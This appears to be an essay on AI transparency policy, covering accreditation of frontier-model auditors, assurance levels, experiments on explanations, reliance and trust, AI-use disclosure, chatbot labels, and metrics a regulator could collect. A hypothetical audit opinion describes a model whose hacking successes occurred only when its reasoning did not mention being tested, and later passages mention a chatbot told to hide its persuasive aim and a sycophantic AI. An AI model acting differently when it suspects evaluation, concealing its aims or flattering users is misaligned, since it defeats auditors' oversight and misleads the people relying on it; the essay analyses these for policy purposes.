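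No established licence exists for auditors of frontier models. The paper recommends accrediting them by tier and speciality, under a body modelled on the one that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. This body could withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. Few people know enough about AI evaluation, computer security and corporate governance to judge a developer alone, so the paper recommends letting firms work together on an audit. Strict entry requirements could leave too few auditors for the work, while loose ones would repeat New York City's experience. Accrediting firms by speciality seems the best compromise, since a firm can be excellent at testing for biological risks without knowing how to audit financial records.

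### What an audit opinion should state

Readers learn little from the word "audited" unless they know how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, they see more confidential information and assess the company as a whole. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out significant deception by the company, and the paper considers the top two levels not yet feasible. Honest auditors today therefore have to acknowledge in their opinions that the company might have deceived them.

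Brundage and colleagues would have every audit report set out its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They would also have it lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. An opinion on the imaginary hacking test might read as follows:

> We examined the claim that professional testers obtained working attack code for 6 of 300 tasks. The claim is accurate for the version released on May 4. We read the logs of all 300 attempts and found no sign of unreported runs in the company's computing records. Our own testers then repeated 60 of the tasks and succeeded on 2. The model's reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test in 45 of those 60, and both successes came from the other 15. We could query the model and retrain a copy on the premises, but the company did not let us interview the staff who set the release limit. We did not examine the security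 of the weights. The regulator chose us and paid our fee from its levy. The company asked us to remove two attack prompts from the public version, and we agreed. This opinion lapses when the company changes the model or its filters.

The auditors' overall success rate of 3% is close to the developer's 2%. But on tasks where the model's reasoning did not mention a test, the auditors' rate is 2 out of 15, or 13%, well above the 5% limit the developer set for itself. With only two successes, this could easily be luck. If suspecting a test made no difference to the model, both successes would fall among those 15 tasks about 6% of the time. The regulator should ask for more realistic tasks before relying on either figure.

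## Measuring whether disclosure earns trust

An auditor can confirm that a disclosure is true, but people who read it may still trust the wrong systems. Asking them how much they trust a system before and after they read about it can give the opposite of the correct answer about whether the disclosure helped them trust the right ones.

Suppose a system advises benefits officers on whether claims are valid and is right in 80 of 100 cases. The table uses illustrative numbers to show what the officers do with its advice.

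| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 68 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| Right answers accepted | 60 of 80 (75%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 35 points | 5 points |
| Correct final decisions | 72 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

The officers now accept wrong answers almost as readily as right ones. If their trust were warranted, they would accept right answers much more often than wrong ones. Anyone who counted only accepted answers would miss this problem and conclude that the explanations had built trust.

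The last row is misleading too. The officers make more correct decisions with explanations because the system is usually right and they now accept nearly everything it suggests. They would do better still, with 80 correct decisions, if they accepted every suggestion without thinking. If the system deteriorated until it was right only half the time, and the officers' acceptance rates stayed the same, they would decide about 53% of cases correctly with explanations and 68% without. An evaluator should therefore report the gap as well as the accuracy.

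Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured one or both. They point out a weakness in simple acceptance rates: an officer who would have reached the right answer anyway shows no judgment by agreeing with the system. Most of the experiments (20 of the 22) had people answer first, then see the advice and decide whether to change their minds. Two ratios capture the cases where the person and the system disagreed and one of them was right:

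> relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the system's right answer ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the system was right

> relative self-reliance = times the person kept their own right answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the system was wrong

Someone who scores high on both can tell whom to believe. The method has a drawback, because many officers see the advice first at work, and they may treat it differently from an officer who has already committed to an answer.

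*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 publications that measured trust but only two that measured reliance.

### Trust in grades and government decisions

One of the best-known experiments on how much to explain took place in an online course where learners graded one another's essays. Software adjusted the grades to allow for harsh or careless graders. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) randomly gave each of 103 learners one of three explanations of their grade. The shortest was a single sentence. The second explained that a statistical procedure had corrected for graders' bias and accuracy, and the longest also showed the raw grades and how the software had adjusted them. The learners rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers. Kizilcec averaged the answers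 into a trust score from 0 to 6.

| Account of the grade | Learners graded well below their own estimate | Other learners |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Explanation of the procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Explanation and raw grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among disappointed learners, trust was higher when they saw an explanation of the procedure but fell again when they also saw the raw grades. Kizilcec suggests that the grades confused them or drew their attention back to the bad result. He found no effect on learners who got roughly the grade they expected. The exact pattern is uncertain because the 103 participants were spread over six groups.

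He concludes that designers should avoid both too little and too much transparency, which follows if the aim is to raise trust. But the experiment did not compare the grades with an instructor's. A learner who lost trust after seeing the raw grades may have been confused, or she may have noticed that one of her peers had graded her carelessly.

Explanations also tend to raise trust in government decisions. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) presented people with a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud, and distinguished between making an algorithm accessible and explaining its decision. Explanations increased trust. According to the study's entry in FORRT's database of replications, Fang and colleagues repeated it in 2025 and found the same, but they also found that access mattered, which the original study had not.

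*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, the second with 1,005 people, on software that makes recommendations to citizens using Dutch police services. Every kind of explanation they tested strengthened trust. The researchers suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. This is troubling because, if they are right, an agency could win as much trust with an empty explanation as with a good one. Experimenters can check for this by giving one group a fluent explanation that contains no information. If trust rises as much in that group as in a group given a real explanation, the content of the real explanation did not cause the increase.

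Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. That correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust, and the results varied widely between studies. Even a much stronger correlation would not show whether people had come to trust the better systems.

### Explanations and over-reliance

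Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a flaw in earlier experiments that credited explanations with improving decisions. In nearly all of them, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people copy it would have seemed to improve their decisions. The benefits officers' 78 correct decisions illustrate the same problem.

Bansal's team recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. In two, participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive. In the third, they answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as the words that had most influenced the answer according to LIME. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

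On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME's explanation reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the tasks, but on the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

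The book reviews were an exception. There, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think the AI's mistakes on those reviews were easy to spot, and that people who had seen a few became more careful.

They also asked participants whether the AI had helped. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw explanations written by an expert, which included a counter-argument when the AI was unsure, said yes, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. A company that surveyed its users would therefore have preferred the explanations, although they did not make people significantly more accurate.

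Later reviews support the main finding. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compared AI advice with and without explanations across 7,706 participants. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The gain was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with the lowest risk, where it could have been due to chance.

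These averages may underestimate what explanations can do for experienced staff. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found that only 10 of the 74 papers in Vaccaro's review included conditions that told people whether their decisions had been right. People can't easily learn when to doubt a system if they never find out when it was wrong. A loan officer who sees which borrowers default has a better chance of learning this, though the feedback may take years.

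Language models may make over-reliance worse because they write fluent explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to its recommendations even when they were wrong. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that explains a system's advice in conversation. People who trusted the system more were better at adopting its right answers but worse at keeping their own right answers. Being able to identify the facts the system had used seemed to help people rely on it appropriately.

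Over-reliance can be avoided. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that explanations helped ordinary people avoid mistakes about radiology reports whether the AI was right or wrong, apparently by prompting them to monitor their own thinking. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis summarise, making people think before they accepted advice improved reliance, as did offering a second opinion. Showing similar examples or the most influential facts had no clear effect. A drafter who wants benefits officers to catch a system's errors should therefore require them to record their own decision first, or to write down why the advice might be wrong, instead of counting on an explanation.

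### Admitting to using AI

People who disclose that they used AI can be trusted less as a result. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total. Ober (2025) gives some of the results in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less if their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Adding that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had checked it, did not prevent the fall. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) notes that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

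In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann trace the loss of trust to a sense that the person disclosing has departed from the normal way of working, is less committed to the job and is less authentic. Some of this may be reasonable, since a student has grounds to worry about a professor who hands grading to an untested program. But Schilke and Reimann point out that people who disclose can lose trust even when the quality of their work is the same, so the penalty doesn't help anyone tell good AI-assisted work from bad.

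The loss of trust that follows disclosure gives people a reason to hide their use of AI, but trust falls further if somebody else exposes them. Suppose a designer loses 20% of her clients' trust if she discloses and 40% if she is exposed. She keeps more trust on average by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. A rule that requires disclosure without any way to detect undisclosed use will therefore mostly penalise honest people.

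### Labels and the rules now in force

The closest test of a real rule examined the EU's requirement that chatbots identify themselves as AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults in late July 2026, days before Article 50 began to apply. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent label in the EU's design before and during the chat, and a third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which told it what to argue for and to hide its aim of persuading people.

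Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the group without a label and by 13.1 points in the group with one, but by only 6.3 points among people who had read the instructions. The ordinary label had little chance of working, since at least 98% of people in every group knew that they had been talking to an AI. Almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The instructions reduced the rise in support by telling people the chatbot's purpose, which they did not already know.

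Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe the smaller shift as a protective effect. They may be right, but the experiment did not compare sound arguments with unsound ones, and the chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence. People who read its instructions may have dismissed good evidence along with bad. Researchers could test this by having one chatbot argue accurately and another make errors, then checking whether disclosure reduces the inaccurate chatbot's influence more.

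Labels can also change people's opinion of a system more than its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on an AI that tends to agree with its users. A warning about this tendency lowered people's trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had limited effect on how far the AI's advice swayed them. A plain AI label did not significantly change even their opinion of it.

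Labels on articles and pictures have some effect, though not always the right one. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which the label "AI-generated" made both true and false headlines seem less accurate. Readers who doubt both equally are no better at telling them apart. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a label consistent with Chinese, European and American rules. It also found that the label made content seem less accurate, but had few wider effects.

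Labelling some content can also change how people judge unlabelled content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes research in which warnings on some items made the others seem more credible, even after the researchers had explained how the labelling worked. If labels appear on only half of the misleading pictures on a site, people may therefore become more likely to believe the other half. An evaluation that tests only labelled pictures would miss this harm.

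None of these experiments tested a register entry or a developer's safety report, and none measured whether disclosure changed what regulators did. Results about labels are a poor guide to either question, because the main readers of a system card are specialists, who may react differently from someone scrolling through a news feed. A government could run its own test by sending a random half of its register entries to the people those systems affect and to local journalists, then comparing the number of complaints and corrections over the following year with those for the other half.

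Opinion polls could help if pollsters asked how much people trust named developers. A poll on how worried people are about AI has the same weakness as a trust score, because it doesn't measure how worried they ought to be. If accurate safety reports reveal serious failures at one company but not at another, people's trust in the first should fall relative to the second after publication. If trust stays the same or falls equally for both, the reports have not helped the public decide whom to trust.

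### When disclosure lowers trust

Companies and officials may argue that a transparency rule has failed if it leaves people less willing to use AI. They are partly right, because distrust can do harm. A patient who refuses a reliable screening test after reading a frightening notice may learn of a cancer too late. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, disclosure lowered trust even though it contained no information about the quality of the work.

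Lower trust in an unreliable system is a success. But a regulator can defend a fall in trust this way only if someone has checked that the system is unreliable.

Checking whether disclosure earns trust requires testing the same form of disclosure on a good system and a bad one. Suppose one screening tool is right 95% of the time and another 60%, and patients follow the advice of each 80% of the time. After reading a disclosure, they follow the better tool 78% of the time and the worse one 34%. Average trust has fallen from 80% to 56%, but the disclosure has worked because it helped patients tell the tools apart. If patients instead followed both tools 56% of the time, the average would be the same, but the disclosure would only have made them warier of both tools. A study that tests one system and reports one average can't distinguish between these outcomes.

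The objection is stronger when people have no alternative. If every hospital in a region uses the worse tool, patients who stop trusting it may avoid screening. That is a reason to make hospitals replace the tool or offer a doctor's assessment, rather than hide the error rate, which would leave patients following bad advice.

### Measures a regulator could collect

A regulator can collect evidence on whether explanations work by requiring companies that make important decisions about people to report how well people understand the explanations and how often challenges succeed, errors are corrected and decisions change.

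To measure comprehension, a company should test people instead of asking whether they found a notice clear. The phone company could ask a random sample of refused applicants whether one fewer missed payment would have been enough for approval. It would not have been enough for the applicant who scored 595. If most people in her position think it would have been, the company needs to rewrite the notice, even if they rate it highly.

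The number of challenges means little by itself. Few challenges could mean that the company makes few mistakes, or that people don't understand its letters. The regulator can tell which by having independent reviewers recheck a random sample of the decisions that nobody challenged.

Suppose a company refuses 10,000 applicants. Of these, 300 challenge the decision and 90 succeed. Reviewers recheck 500 of the other 9,700 refusals and find that 10 (2%) were wrong, which suggests about 194 unchallenged mistakes in all. If the company decided the 300 challenges correctly, the results are as follows:

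| | Wrong refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged | 90 | 210 |
| Not challenged (estimated) | 194 | 9,506 |
| Share challenged | 32% | 2% |

The 30-point gap is the real-world counterpart of the gap for the benefits officers, and shows how much more likely people are to object when they have good reason to. If the company introduces a better notice and the gap widens, the notice is helping people distrust the decisions that are wrong. The regulator would need a larger sample to be sure, because with only 10 errors in 500, the true share of wrong refusals that people challenged could be between about a fifth and a half.

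The company should count corrected errors separately from changed decisions. If the phone customer proves that she made the June payment on time, the company must correct her record, even though it would still refuse her. If it reported only reversals, it would leave out her correction, which may matter the next time she applies. The company should also report how long corrections took and whether it checked other people's records for the same error.

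The count of changed decisions should include changes to the system itself, such as a new cut-off or a fact that the company stopped using after complaints. A regulator should not set a target for reversals, because a company could meet it by refusing more people at first and then reversing its decisions for those who complain.

The same approach works for safety reports. An office that receives them can test whether its staff can find the release threshold and the untested risks in a report. It can also record each time a report led it to demand another test, investigate a developer or change its advice to government buyers, and what the developer did next.
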